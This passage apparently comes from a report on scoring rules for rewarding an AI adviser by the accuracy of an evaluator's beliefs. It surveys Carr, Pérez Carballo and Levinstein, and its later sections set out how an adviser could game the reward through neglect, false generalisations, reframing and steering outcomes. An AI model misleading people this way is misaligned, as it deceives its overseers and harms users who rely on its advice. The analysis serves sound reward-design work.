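In *Epistemic Expansions*, Carr considers when gaining new concepts is an improvement, where gaining a concept means becoming able to distinguish possibilities that one could not distinguish before. She starts from the modest claims that giving up an opinion is sometimes irrational and that forming one on a new matter is sometimes rational. She argues that dropping a credence is a way of changing it, and that people should not change their credences unless their evidence changes. In favour of gaining opinions, she gives the example of someone who acquires new credences that all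 match the truth perfectly, and who is surely no worse off than before.

Both claims count against adding up penalties. Under that rule, any new opinion short of certainty increases the total penalty, so a person would score best by having opinions only on logical truths and falsehoods, about which they can be certain.

Adding propositions also raises a problem for averaging. Carr describes someone with a credence of 0.8 in a truth, A, who then considers another truth, B, and gives it 0.6. Her average Brier penalty rises from 0.04 to 0.10, although she has gone from having no view about B to leaning the right way. Her own credences also give her an expected penalty of 0.16 on A and 0.24 on B, so she expects to lower her average by forgetting about B.

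If we add up positive scores instead, so that even a badly wrong credence earns a little, every new opinion raises the total unless it is as wrong as it could be. Carr thinks this is a reasonable position for someone who values new concepts for their own sake. But it has the odd consequence that a person who becomes certain of both a new proposition and its negation scores better than she did before she considered either. The rule also seems to reward inventing distinctions. Carr imagines calling her friend Rachel "Srachel" on Tuesdays, and then considering whether Rachel and Srachel are different people. Carr replies that such inventions may not mark any real distinction, and that if they do, an ideally rational person would not mind the clutter. The clutter would still be a problem for a reader with limited time, such as an engineer who has an afternoon to read a report.

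Carr's remaining proposal treats having no opinion as equal to having the least opinionated one available. On a yes/no question, that is a credence of 0.5, which has a Brier penalty of 0.25. A new opinion is then an improvement if it does "better than chance". The engineer's new credence of 0.6 that bacteria are attacking the piles lowers her penalty by 0.09, to 0.16, if they are, and raises it by 0.11, to 0.36, if they aren't. Under this rule, nobody gains automatically by having more or fewer opinions, and with a strictly proper score, nobody expects to do better by dropping one.

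This is the most sensible of the four rules, but Carr points out that there may be no objective way to pick the least opinionated credences. Suppose that there are no such bacteria in the mud and that the engineer, after reading the summary, gives a credence of 0.4 to "no bacteria". On the list "bacteria" and "no bacteria", her total penalty is 0.72, against 0.50 for someone with equal credences, so she has done worse than chance. Now suppose the summary had distinguished three kinds of bacteria and she had given each a credence of 0.2, leaving 0.4 for "no bacteria" as before. On this list of four answers, her penalty is 0.48, against 0.75 for equal credences, so she has done better than chance. Whether acquiring the opinions counts as progress therefore depends on how the list is divided.

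### Downwards propriety

Pérez Carballo, in *Downwards Propriety in Epistemic Utility Theory*, asks which scores ensure that people never expect to do better by having fewer opinions. Ordinary proper scores do not ensure this, because they compare a person's credences only with other credences on the same list of answers.

Pérez Carballo sees no reason to limit the comparison in this way. We assume that the engineer, who has credences in "within five years", "in five to twenty years" and "later or never", could have had different credences in those three answers. In the same sense, she could have had credences only in "within five years" and "later than that", since the shorter list uses only distinctions she already makes. A longer list might use a distinction she can't make, so longer lists are not open to her in the same way. A score is downwards proper if someone whose credences obey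 the laws of probability never expects a better result from credences on a shorter list formed by merging some of her answers.

The plain Brier score fails this test as badly as possible. If the engineer keeps merging answers, her list will end up containing only a tautology, such as "the deck will need replacing at some time or never". She can be certain of that, so her penalty is zero whatever happens. Anyone with an uncertain opinion about anything has a penalty above zero, so she beats them in every possible case.

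A bonus for each answer on the list can repair this, if it is large enough. Let θ be the bonus, and suppose someone has credences x and y in two answers. She expects a Brier penalty of x(1 − x) on one and y(1 − y) on the other, so if she keeps them separate she expects to score

2θ − x(1 − x) − y(1 − y).

If she merges them into one answer with a credence of x + y, she expects

θ − (x + y)(1 − x − y).

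Subtracting the second line from the first leaves θ − 2xy, so she has no reason to merge the answers as long as θ is at least 2xy. The term 2xy reaches its maximum of 0.5 when both credences are one half, as with a fair coin. The Brier score is therefore downwards proper only with a bonus θ of at least 0.5 per answer, the threshold that Pérez Carballo proves.

The "natural" bonus of 0.25 is too small. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails would score 2 × 0.25 − 0.5 = 0, whereas someone who had never thought about the coin and believed only the tautology would score 0.25.

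We could add a bonus of 0.5, but Pérez Carballo argues that nothing about accuracy justifies that number. With that bonus, a credence in a truth has positive value if it is above about 0.293, and it is hard to see what is special about that threshold. A more principled rule would be that any credence in a truth is better than none, which takes a bonus of 1. But then someone who is almost certain that burning wood releases phlogiston, which does not exist, has better beliefs about this than someone who has never considered it. Pérez Carballo also imagines one person guessing that a coin will land heads while another declines to guess. If it lands tails, it would be odd for the guesser to claim to have come closer to the truth.

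Comparisons with longer lists also create a problem. Pettigrew has shown that, on certain assumptions, any set of credences that obeys the laws of probability scores worse in every case than some set of credences on a more finely divided list of propositions. He responds by comparing people only with others who have opinions on the same propositions. Pérez Carballo replies that excluding longer lists is enough to avoid this result, and that the result gives no reason to exclude shorter ones.

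Pérez Carballo concludes that accuracy-first philosophers can either deny that the value of a set of beliefs depends only on the values of the individual credences in it, or let the value of a credence depend on what its proposition is about.

### What an adviser could earn under each rule

Suppose the engineer starts with a credence of 0.8 in each of two truths about the deck and 0.5 that the piers are sound. Her penalties are 0.04, 0.04 and 0.25, which average 0.11. The table gives the adviser's reward for three messages. One leads her to drop the question about the piers. Another gives her a trivial truth she had not considered, say that bolt 4,117 is steel, which she now believes with a credence of 0.99. The last warns her about the bacteria, which really are there, and leaves her with a credence of 0.6 that they are. The figures follow from the rules and are not observations of how any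 AI system has behaved.

| Rule | She drops the piers | She learns about the bolt | She learns about the bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total penalty, no bonus | +0.25 | −0.0001 | −0.16 |
| Total with a bonus of 0.25 | 0 | +0.2499 | +0.09 |
| Total with a bonus of 0.5 | −0.25 | +0.4999 | +0.34 |
| Average penalty | +0.07 | +0.03 | −0.01 |
| Only propositions she had opinions on both times | 0 | 0 | 0 |

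No rule in the table gives more credit for the warning than for the bolt. The warning concerns something uncertain, so the engineer can hardly be as sure of it as she is about a bolt.

If the score were a total with a bonus for each proposition, the adviser would do best by supplying trivial truths in bulk. In the original bridge example, the misleading summary left the engineer with a net loss of 0.35. With a bonus of 0.25, two facts about bolts would add about 0.50 and turn that loss into a gain, and a bridge has thousands of bolts. Carr's "better than chance" rule has the same weakness, because for a single yes/no question it gives the same reward as a bonus of 0.25.

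How much the adviser could gain this way depends on what counts as having an opinion. Pérez Carballo mentions that a person might count as having opinions on every proposition she is able to consider, or only on those she is considering at the moment. On the broader definition, pointing out the bolt adds nothing to the engineer's list, because she was always able to consider it. On the narrower one, the adviser gains something every time it reminds her of an obvious fact.

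If the score is the engineer's average penalty, the adviser can improve it by leading her away from hard questions. It might tell her that "sound" has no agreed engineering definition, or that the piers are another department's responsibility. She would know no more than before, but her average penalty would fall from 0.11 to 0.04. Adding trivial truths would also lower the average, because the questions on which she does badly would count for less. If the penalties are summed instead, the adviser has an even stronger incentive to remove opinions and none to add them.

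People rarely lose an opinion altogether, but they do leave answers blank, so a questionnaire with a "don't know" box raises the same issue in practice. If the developer leaves blanks out of the total penalty, the adviser can lower the penalty by making the engineer doubtful enough to tick the box. If the developer counts a blank as 0.5, the adviser gains nothing by turning an honest 0.5 into a blank. It would still gain by replacing a confident mistake with a blank, which seems right because the engineer is better off without the mistake.

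### Asking the same questions before and after

The simplest solution is to fix a list of questions in advance and require an answer to every one both before and after the message. Each question then has two scores to compare, so bonuses cancel, and the adviser earns nothing for bolts unless the list includes a question about them.

If the list includes a question about bacteria, the engineer first learns of the possibility from the questionnaire and may look it up herself, so the adviser gets no credit for raising it. If the list leaves the bacteria out, the adviser gets no credit for the warning either. The developer also has to decide which answers to offer, and psychologists have found that this affects the probabilities people give.

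An early demonstration is *Fault Trees* (1978), in which Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people how often various problems are to blame when a car fails to start. Some people saw a list of six specific kinds of problem, such as a flat battery, plus "all other problems", to which they attributed about 8% of failures on average. Others saw the list with three of the specific problems removed, so "all other problems" had to cover those too. Judging by the first group's answers, that category's share should have risen to about 47%, but the second group gave it only 14%. Most of the missing probability went to the problems still on the list.

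Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, tested one explanation, that people lean towards giving an equal share of probability to every possibility they have in mind. They described the same event in two ways. Asking for the probability that Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week suggests two possibilities, with equal shares of 1/2. Asking for the probability that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday suggests seven, with equal shares of 1/7. In four studies, people's answers shifted towards whichever equal share the wording suggested. Another explanation is that people forget whatever the list does not mention, but that is less likely here, because nobody needs reminding that the week has other days.

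In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Fox and Robert Clemen extended this finding to the formal procedures analysts use to obtain probabilities from experts. Across five studies, they found the same bias towards equal probabilities, both for separate events and for quantities divided into ranges. They suggest that people start from equal probabilities and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis were still susceptible to it.

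A rough calculation shows how this could distort an accuracy gain. Suppose the engineer thinks there is an 80% chance that the deck will need replacement within five years, and it does. Suppose also that her reported probability moves only halfway from equal shares to that 80%. (The halfway figure is an assumption, not a result from these studies.) If the list offers "within five years" and "later", she starts at 1/2 and reports 0.65. If it divides "later" into five periods, she starts at 1/6 and reports about 0.48. Her Brier penalties on "within five years" are about 0.12 and 0.27, respectively. A developer who used the longer list before the message and the shorter one after it would record a gain of about 0.14 even if the message gave her no information.

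Using the same list both times prevents that error but not every distortion. If the engineer's considered opinion on a yes/no question moves from 0.5 to 0.8, but she adjusts only halfway from equal shares, her reported credence moves from 0.5 to 0.65 and the adviser earns 0.13 instead of 0.21. The adviser would earn more from a message that made her more willing to depart from equal shares, even if her considered opinion stayed the same. The way the adviser divides up the possibilities in its summary can also influence which ones she has in mind, and so shift her answers even when the developer keeps the list fixed.

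These experiments recorded people's answers to questions, and do not establish how long the effect lasts once people stop looking at the list. If the engineer already knows a subject well, her answer may be a slightly distorted report of an unchanged opinion. If she has never considered the subject, such as the bacteria, she has to form an opinion in order to answer, and the categories in front of her help determine it. The score from before the message then partly measures the effect of the questionnaire.

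A developer can reduce this problem by questioning two similar groups once each, one that has read the message and one that has not. That way, nobody answers the questions twice or reads the message with the questionnaire in mind. Both groups will still lean towards giving each category on the developer's list an equal share, so the developer can also give part of each group a list that is divided differently and see how much the measured gain changes.

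## Counting only the questions that matter

A developer who asks the same questions before and after the message still has to choose the questions. The developer could score the evaluator only on those that matter. Pérez Carballo (2018) observes in *Good Questions* that a true botanical theory is worth more than true beliefs about the number of plants in North Dakota, even if we set aside the practical uses of botany. On this view, the scored set should reflect what people want to know, explain or decide, and should exclude questions about bolt 4,117.

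Editors and researchers already choose topics by importance. Levinstein (2018), in *An objection of varying importance to epistemic utility theory*, imagines Wikipedia turning down a well-documented history of one man's front lawn. Researchers study the early universe for its own sake, but nobody studies the number of neutrons in the average cat. Importance can't just mean usefulness, because Wikipedia publishes articles on medieval heresies and quasars, which few readers will ever use to make a decision.

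If Daphne's extra 999 million opinions are about lawns and cats, they no longer put her ahead of Phoebe. We still have to decide what makes a question matter.

### Questions someone wants answered

Alvin Goldman, in *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), judges beliefs by their accuracy on questions that someone wants answered. If the engineer wants to know when the deck will need replacing, she is judged on her credences in the possible answers, not on her credences about bolts. Carr (2025), in *Interventions in inquiry*, expresses a version of this idea as a Brier score that covers only the possible answers to the question someone is investigating.

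This fits how people usually ask for advice. A traveller who asks when the next train leaves has no reason to complain if the answer leaves out the history of the railway.

But people don't always know what to ask. The engineer asked only about the deck because she had no reason to worry about the piers. If only her question counts, the misleading summary from the first example gets its full reward of 0.21. A defender of Goldman's view could also count the questions she would ask if they occurred to her. This is sensible, but someone else then has to guess what those questions are. It is even harder to guess whether she would ask about the bacteria, because she had never heard of them. Carr leaves open whether the value of an inquiry should depend on a particular question, partly because science is valuable for discovering things nobody had thought to ask about.

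### What a question is worth

Pérez Carballo values a question by how much better off a person can expect to be after learning the answer. The method comes from the statistician I. J. Good.

Someone has to predict how two coins will land. The first is fair and the second has a 70% chance of heads. A correct prediction of heads then tails pays $5, tails then heads pays $10, two tails pay $15, and two heads pay nothing. Her best prediction is tails then heads, which pays $3.50 on average. Before she chooses, an oracle offers to tell her how one of the coins will land.

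- If she learns that the first coin will land heads, she will switch to heads then tails, which is now worth $1.50, while her original choice is worth nothing. If she learns that it will land tails, she will keep her original choice. The question is therefore worth half of $1.50, or $0.75.
- If she learns that the second coin will land tails, she will switch to two tails, which is now worth $7.50. If she learns that it will land heads, she will keep her original choice. The question is worth 30% of $7.50, or $2.25.

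She should ask about the second coin, even though she is less sure about the first.

Pérez Carballo then measures a question's value in accuracy instead of money, as the amount of accuracy a person can expect to gain from learning the answer. In his example, a coin is either fair or has an 80% chance of tails, and someone will toss it three times. There are sixteen possibilities, one for each combination of the coin's type and the three results. The table gives the value of learning whether the coin is biased and of learning how the first toss lands.

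| Credence that the coin is biased | Bias question (Brier) | First toss (Brier) | Bias question (log) | First toss (log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 0.691 |
| 0.3 | 0.092 | 0.086 | 0.611 | 0.677 |
| 0.5 | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.693 | 0.647 |
| 0.7 | 0.092 | 0.097 | 0.611 | 0.602 |
| 0.9 | 0.040 | 0.124 | 0.325 | 0.539 |

At a credence of 0.5, the bias question is worth more on both scores. At 0.9, the person has little left to learn about the bias, and on the Brier score the first toss is worth about three times as much. The two scores disagree at 0.3 and 0.7, although Pérez Carballo reports that they agree in 35 of 45 similar cases.

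The Brier values also depend on how finely someone divides the possibilities. If the coin will be tossed only once, there are four possibilities instead of sixteen. The Brier values at a credence of 0.7 then become 0.248 for the bias question and 0.240 for the toss, so the bias question has the higher value. The log values stay the same.

Two questions can offer the same expected gain in accuracy even when one seems more important. Suppose a coin was equally likely to be fair or to be biased with an 80% chance of heads, and it then landed heads in four of five tosses. A person's credence that it is biased should now be about 0.72. Suppose she also has a credence of 0.72 that the coin was minted five days ago. She can expect the same accuracy gain from learning either answer, but only the bias would help to explain the four heads. Pérez Carballo concludes that accuracy should count for more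 on propositions that would help to explain something.

He suggests that a good explanation makes the outcome stable, meaning that it would still have happened if circumstances had been slightly different. Suppose a lecturer expects a pile of student papers on her desk but finds only copies of a colleague's paper. Perhaps the whole department happened to print that paper just before she printed the students' work, and she picked up the wrong pile. Or perhaps the colleague, who was waiting for comments, got the custodian to let her in and swapped the papers. The swap is the better explanation because the colleague was determined to make it, whereas a few seconds' difference at the printer would have prevented the mix-up. Accuracy about the swap therefore matters more.

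These weights depend on what someone is trying to explain. For someone asking why the coin is so shiny, its date would matter more than its bias. Pérez Carballo also concedes that stability is a poor guide to explaining very improbable events, which makes it less useful for investigating why a bridge collapsed.

### Scores built from decisions

Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, values credences by the decisions they lead to. In his example, Alice is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If she takes it, she loses 1 if it rains and 2 if it stays dry. If she leaves it at home, she loses 4 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. She should take it if her credence in rain is above 0.4. She does the same thing, and loses the same amount, whether her credence is 0.5 or 0.9.

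Every yes/no decision of this kind has a cutoff, q. We can rescale the losses so that a person loses 1 − q if she wrongly fails to act and q if she wrongly acts. Since she doesn't know which decisions she will face, she averages the losses over all the cutoffs. She gives each cutoff a weight, m(q), that reflects how likely such a decision is and how much is at stake. The penalty for a credence of x is then

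∫ₓ¹ (1 − q) m(q) dq if the proposition is true, and

∫₀ˣ q m(q) dq if it is false.

The statistician Mark Schervish proved that any score built this way is proper, and that it is strictly proper if m(q) is above zero almost everywhere. Apart from some uninteresting exceptions, every proper score has this form. Setting m(q) to 2 everywhere gives the Brier score, with penalties (1 − x)² and x², which suits someone who considers every cutoff equally important. Setting m(q) to 1/(q(1 − q)) gives the log score, which suits someone whose decisions depend on differences close to 0 or 1. Levinstein gives the example of a homeowner buying fire insurance, who cares a great deal whether the chance of a fire is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The log score fits her only approximately, because she doesn't care whether the chance is 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million.

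Suppose the engineer's credence about the deck affects only one decision: the city will order a new deck only if she is more than 95% sure that it is needed. If it is needed and a message moves her from 0.5 to 0.7, her Brier score improves by 0.16, but her decision-based score doesn't change, because the city does the same thing either way. A move from 0.94 to 0.96 would improve her Brier score by only 0.002, but her decision-based score by 0.05. If the deck didn't need replacing, that same move would lower her decision-based score by 0.95.

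An adviser rewarded on that decision alone has no reason to correct the engineer unless it can move her credence across the cutoff. The engineer has no reason to report her credence carefully either, because every credence from 0 to 0.95 gets the same score. Giving other cutoffs some weight solves both problems. It is sensible anyway, since she might face other decisions.

The choice of score also affects which information is worth having. In another of Levinstein's examples, Alice is 50% confident that her team will win. She can find out who is pitching, which will move her to 75% or 25%, or use a source that has a 20% chance of revealing the result and otherwise reveals nothing. Checking the pitcher is better under the Brier score, with an expected penalty of 0.1875 against 0.2 for the other source. The other source is slightly better under the log score, with an expected penalty of about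 0.55 against 0.56. If her only decision has a cutoff of 0.95, learning who is pitching is worthless because it can't move her past the cutoff.

Levinstein scores a set of propositions by adding up their individual scores, giving more weight to those more likely to affect a decision. Whether it will rain counts for more than whether the Sahara contains an odd number of grains of sand. He admits that this does not settle how finely to divide the possibilities. If Alice is happy to walk in a drizzle, her decision about the umbrella depends on whether it will rain heavily, not just on whether it will rain.

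### What exams suggest about scoring

Daoust and Côté-Bouchard point out in *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules* that teachers also choose scoring rules to suit their purposes. If students lose no points for a wrong answer, they should guess whenever they are unsure. If they lose as many points for a wrong answer as they gain for a right one, they should guess only when they are more than 50% confident. Some tests let students say how confident they are. A student who claims to be extremely confident might gain two points if right and lose five if wrong, so making that claim is better than leaving the question blank only if she is more than about 71% confident. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard suggest that penalties for wrong answers may suit trainee doctors, who should not get used to guessing.

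They argue that the same freedom applies to scoring credences, and that valuing accuracy does not by itself require a proper score. The Brier score squares the distance from the truth, but we could raise that distance to the power of 1.5 or 3 instead. Someone who knows that an event has a 70% chance would then do best to exaggerate to about 0.84 under the first rule, or hedge to about 0.60 under the second, even though both rules still give better scores to credences closer to the truth.

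One objection is that exams are designed to find out what students know, whereas philosophers want to measure how accurate someone's beliefs are. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard reply that even if we knew exactly what a student believed, we would still have to choose how to score it. That may be right, but a developer is in the teacher's position and has to find out what the evaluator believes. An improper score makes this harder by giving the evaluator a reason to misreport. Levinstein's method can serve different purposes without this drawback. For instance, a developer could discourage trainee doctors from acting on weak evidence by giving more weight to high cutoffs. This would penalize unjustified confidence more heavily, but the doctors would still do best by reporting their real credences.

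### Weights that depend on the answer

Fixed importance weights do not affect propriety either. If a developer decides in advance that the piers count twice as much as the deck, the engineer's expected penalty doubles for every report she could make about the piers, so she still does best to report her real credence.

Propriety can fail if the weight depends on the answer. Suppose that a proposition counts once if it is true and three times if it is false, perhaps because the developer wants to discourage false alarms. For someone with a credence of p who reports x, the expected penalty is then

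p(1 − x)² + 3(1 − p)x²,

which is lowest at

x = p / (p + 3(1 − p)).

Someone with a credence of 0.5 therefore does best to report 0.25. Her expected penalty is then 0.375, compared with 0.5 if she reports her actual credence.

A developer who wants to penalize false alarms three times as heavily as missed problems can instead use a decision-based score with a cutoff of 0.75. The penalty is then 0.75 for a false alarm and 0.25 for a missed problem, but nobody gains by misreporting. Spreading the weight over a range of cutoffs, with most of it near 0.75, makes the score strictly proper. Levinstein accepts that accuracy-first philosophers can handle at least some cases where a proposition's importance depends on whether it is true.

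His main objection concerns cases in which a question's importance depends on whether something else is true. Details of Lyndon Johnson's early life are worth knowing because he became president of the United States. He almost lost his second Senate race. A loss would have ended his career, and few people would have needed to know much about him. Similarly, someone who wants to understand the greatest problem facing humanity should learn about machine learning if the problem is AI, the carbon cycle if it is climate change, and crop yields if it is famine.

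A bridge example shows why this causes trouble. Suppose the question of whether heavy lorries use the bridge at night counts three times as much if the girders have metal fatigue as if they don't. The engineer's credence that lorries use it at night is 0.5. She thinks fatigue is 80% likely if they do and 20% likely if they don't.

| Lorries at night | Fatigue | Her credence | Weight | Credence × weight |
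|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Yes | No | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| No | No | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

Her best report about the lorries is the "yes" share of the weighted total, 1.3/2.0, or 0.65. If she came to believe that fatigue was unrelated to night traffic, her best report would fall to 0.5, even though her opinion about the lorries had not changed.

Levinstein proves that this problem is general. Suppose a score adds up a separate penalty for each proposition, always improves when a credence moves closer to the truth, and changes smoothly. If it gives a proposition different weights in two situations where the proposition has the same truth value, it can't be proper. Levinstein considers letting the value of one credence depend on others, but isn't convinced that this is justified or that a suitable score exists. He tentatively concludes that accuracy-first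 philosophy cannot account for everything that makes beliefs valuable.

A 2023 reply accepts the proof but avoids one of its assumptions. Levinstein applies weights to a proper score, which makes it improper, whereas the reply starts with an improper score chosen so that the weights make it proper. In effect, the developer works out how an honest person would be tempted to shift her report under the weights, and makes that shift for her. If the engineer reports 0.5 about the lorries, the developer scores her as though she had reported 0.65, so she has no reason to exaggerate.

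The mathematics works, but to know how far to shift the report, the developer must already have the probabilities that an honest report should match. The reply concedes that this is demanding. If those probabilities are the engineer's own credences, the developer doesn't know them yet, which is the reason for asking her. The developer could also ask for her credences about fatigue and calculate the shift from those, but then her score on the lorries would depend on what she said about fatigue. Fixing the weights before anyone knows the answers is much simpler, even though some questions will turn out to be more important than expected.

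### Who sets the weights, and when

Whoever sets the weights also decides which mistakes go unmeasured. In the original bridge example, the misleading summary gained 0.21 on the deck and lost 0.56 on the piers, so the adviser earns a positive reward for it if the piers count for less than three-eighths as much as the deck. A city treasurer worried mainly about the cost of a new deck might well choose such a weight, but someone who drives across the bridge every day probably would not.

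The engineer could choose the weights herself, but her interests may change once she reads the summary. Suppose she starts out caring equally about the deck and the piers. The summary wrongly convinces her that the piers are sound, so she cuts their weight to a tenth. With her new weights, the summary has a net gain of about 0.15 instead of a loss of 0.35, because the sentence that misled her about the piers also led her to reduce their weight.

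Pérez Carballo's measure has the same weakness. Under the Brier score, the expected gain from learning the answer to a yes/no question is p(1 − p), where p is the credence that the answer is yes. When the engineer's credence that the piers are sound rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the value of asking about them falls from 0.25 to 0.09, even though she now has more to learn. Relying on Levinstein's decisions is no safer if the engineer predicts them after reading the summary, because someone who is sure that the piers are sound doesn't expect to make many decisions about them.

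Using the interests she had before the message prevents this, but it gives no credit for the warning about bacteria. The best compromise is probably for someone other than the adviser, with broad knowledge of how bridges fail, to set the weights in advance. That person would know to include the piers and might think of the bacteria.

Scoring an adviser on a well-chosen question can still reward the wrong behaviour if the adviser can influence the answer. Carr describes a biologist who can either observe an isolated ecosystem, whose future is hard to predict, or burn it to ash, which would make her beliefs about its future much more accurate. Someone who wants to know where a flock of birds will be next January could lure them to a sanctuary. Carr argues that the biologist has no duty to burn the ecosystem, because inquiry aims to discover truths, not create them.

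A defender could reply that the biologist learns about scientific laws by observing the ecosystem, and that these laws deserve extra weight. Carr answers that we can imagine many similar ecosystems from which the biologist would learn the same laws. Carr also notes that whether burning or observing wins depends on the list of propositions, so anyone who wants observing to win has to justify ruling out the lists on which it loses.

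An adviser could exploit this. If the scored question is whether the city will close the bridge this year, the adviser might persuade the engineer to close it. She would then be almost certain of the right answer, but she might have closed a safe bridge.

Carr explores, without committing to it, a rule that counts only propositions whose chances the inquirer cannot affect. A similar rule for an adviser would exclude anything the adviser or the engineer could bring about. That favours questions about the present condition of the piers over questions about what the city will do. But people often want to know about things they can influence. For these cases, Carr suggests counting propositions about how the answer depends on what they do, such as whether the bridge would have had to close whatever the engineer decided. Such questions are useful, but a developer often cannot check the answers.

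Carr's rule also has the problem that Schoenfield noted, because it doesn't penalize incoherent credences in the excluded propositions. To avoid this, the developer has to give every proposition at least a little weight. The developer can do this without asking every question by drawing questions at random, with the important ones more likely to be drawn.

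## How an adviser can gain on the scored questions and mislead on the rest

The adviser's reward depends only on the evaluator's answers to the scored questions, however carefully a developer chooses and weights those questions. Two messages that lead to the same answers earn the same reward, whatever else they lead her to believe. An adviser can therefore earn a reward in at least four ways without leaving the evaluator better informed overall.

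- It can neglect the unscored questions and put all its effort into the scored ones. This requires only that something is in short supply, such as space in the message or the evaluator's time.
- It can offer a false generalisation that happens to fit the scored questions. This requires the scored questions to differ from the others in some way the evaluator doesn't know about, and requires her to apply the generalisation to both.
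- It can deliberately trade one false belief for several true ones. This requires a falsehood that will lead the evaluator to truths she would otherwise have missed, and an adviser that can foresee this.
- It can change her framing, meaning which possibilities she considers and how she divides and describes them. This requires her to rely on the adviser for an overview of the subject, and requires the scored questions to fit within the new framing.

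### Twenty software modules

Suppose a company's security manager has to decide which of twenty software modules to use, and she starts with a credence of 0.5 that each is safe. The developer scores her on modules 1 to 10, eight of which are safe. Only two of modules 11 to 20 are safe. The adviser could send any of three messages.

- Message A: Eight of modules 1 to 10 are safe and two of modules 11 to 20.
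- Message B: Eight of modules 1 to 10 are safe.
- Message C: 80% of the modules are safe.

The manager believes what she reads, so each of the three messages raises her credence in the safety of each scored module from 0.5 to 0.8. Her Brier penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.04 on the eight safe ones and rises to 0.64 on the two unsafe ones, so her average penalty falls to 0.16. On the other ten modules, her credence falls to 0.2 after message A, stays at 0.5 after message B, and rises to 0.8 after message C.

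| Message | Gain per question, modules 1 to 10 | Gain per question, modules 11 to 20 | Gain per question, all twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.09 | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| B | +0.09 | 0 | +0.045 |
| C | +0.09 | −0.27 | −0.09 |

Message B is neglect and message C is a false generalisation. Message C leaves the manager worse off than no advice, but the adviser scores as much for it as for message A. The three messages also tie under the log score. Each gains about 0.19 a question on the scored modules, although message C loses about 0.64 a question on the others. The tie also remains if the adviser knows more. An adviser that knew the state of every module could tell the manager exactly which of the first ten were safe and score the maximum of 0.25 a question, whether it then added a true claim about the other ten, a false one, or nothing.

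When several messages earn the same reward, any small advantage can decide which one the adviser learns to send. Suppose the developer discourages padding by subtracting 0.001 from the average gain for every word. Message A has fifteen words, message B has eight and message C has six, so they earn 0.075, 0.082 and 0.084. Message C also takes less work, because the adviser can send it without looking at modules 11 to 20. An adviser that examined only the first ten modules and assumed the rest were similar would send message C without intending to deceive.

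A small advantage could also favour the truth. If earlier training had given the adviser even a slight tendency towards honesty, that might be enough to rule out message C. The reward here neither encourages nor discourages the false generalisation.

A rule against false statements would be of limited help. Suppose the adviser checks only the first ten modules and truthfully writes that 80% of the modules it checked are safe. The manager may well draw the same conclusion as she would from message C. Users of a sycophantic assistant make the same mistake when they take its hand-picked examples to be typical.

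The harm from message C depends on how far the two groups of modules differ. If a proportion r of the unscored modules are safe, moving her credence in each to 0.8 gives an average gain of 0.6r − 0.39. The gain is positive if more than 65% of them are safe, so the generalisation does no damage when the scored modules are roughly typical. That is one reason to draw the scored questions at random from all twenty.

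The manager could protect herself by ignoring what the adviser says about modules she knows nobody will score. But she would also ignore the second half of message A, which is true and would have improved her beliefs about modules 11 to 20 by 0.09 per question.

### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about what happens when a robot's objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond a certain point nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another.

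If the robot eventually settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the robot could do better by reducing it slightly and using the resources this frees to increase an attribute in its objective, so the state wouldn't be final.

Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the wellbeing of the community. Their utility is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and quality start at 1, and diversity and wellbeing at 7, for a total of 16. The best mix is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designers put only revenue and quality into the objective, and no attribute can fall below zero, the system will end up with about 7.1 each of revenue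 and quality and no diversity or wellbeing, for a total of about 14.1. It could pass through the best mix on the way, so the designers might see their utility rise for some time before it fell.

Under a stronger version of the theorem, the person's utility eventually falls below any given level, as long as at least one missing attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete objective if changing the world too much in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are one way to meet that condition, since each further unit of an attribute is then worth less relative to the resources it takes.

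Economists studied this problem earlier, in models of an employer who designs incentives for a worker whose actions are hard to observe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects the problem to those models and lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among works that propose limiting how hard an AI system optimizes a flawed objective.

An adviser's scarce resource is usually space or the reader's attention. If an adviser initially divides a page evenly between the bridge deck and the piers, training it on questions about the deck will tend to make it leave out the piers. So the theorem covers neglect, and explains why an adviser might send message B instead of message A. It doesn't really explain message C, because misleading the manager about modules 11 to 20 frees no space or attention that the adviser could use to inform her about modules 1 to 10. (Message C is two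 words shorter than message B, so a tight enough word limit could bring it within the theorem.) Trades and changes of framing fall outside the theorem too, since neither has to save any resources. The stronger version also needs care, because neglect alone doesn't change the manager's beliefs about the other modules, and even the worst possible belief has a Brier penalty of only 1.

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to build a robot that leaves the missing attributes unchanged, so that any gain on a suitable objective is a real gain for the person. An adviser that left all unscored beliefs unchanged would send message B. This is safer than sending message C, but the manager would miss what they could have learned from message A.

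The other remedy is to let the person revise the objective at regular intervals. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot might do great damage to a missing attribute for a tiny gain on its objective, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. The result is better if the robot is assumed to be "efficient", meaning that it never changes more than its objective requires. The person can then guarantee some improvement by always choosing the attributes that currently matter most, provided the robot moves in small enough steps. But an efficient adviser would never send message C, because message B earns just as much without disturbing the manager's other beliefs. A developer whose adviser might send message C therefore can't rely on the guarantee.

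### Trading one false belief for several true ones

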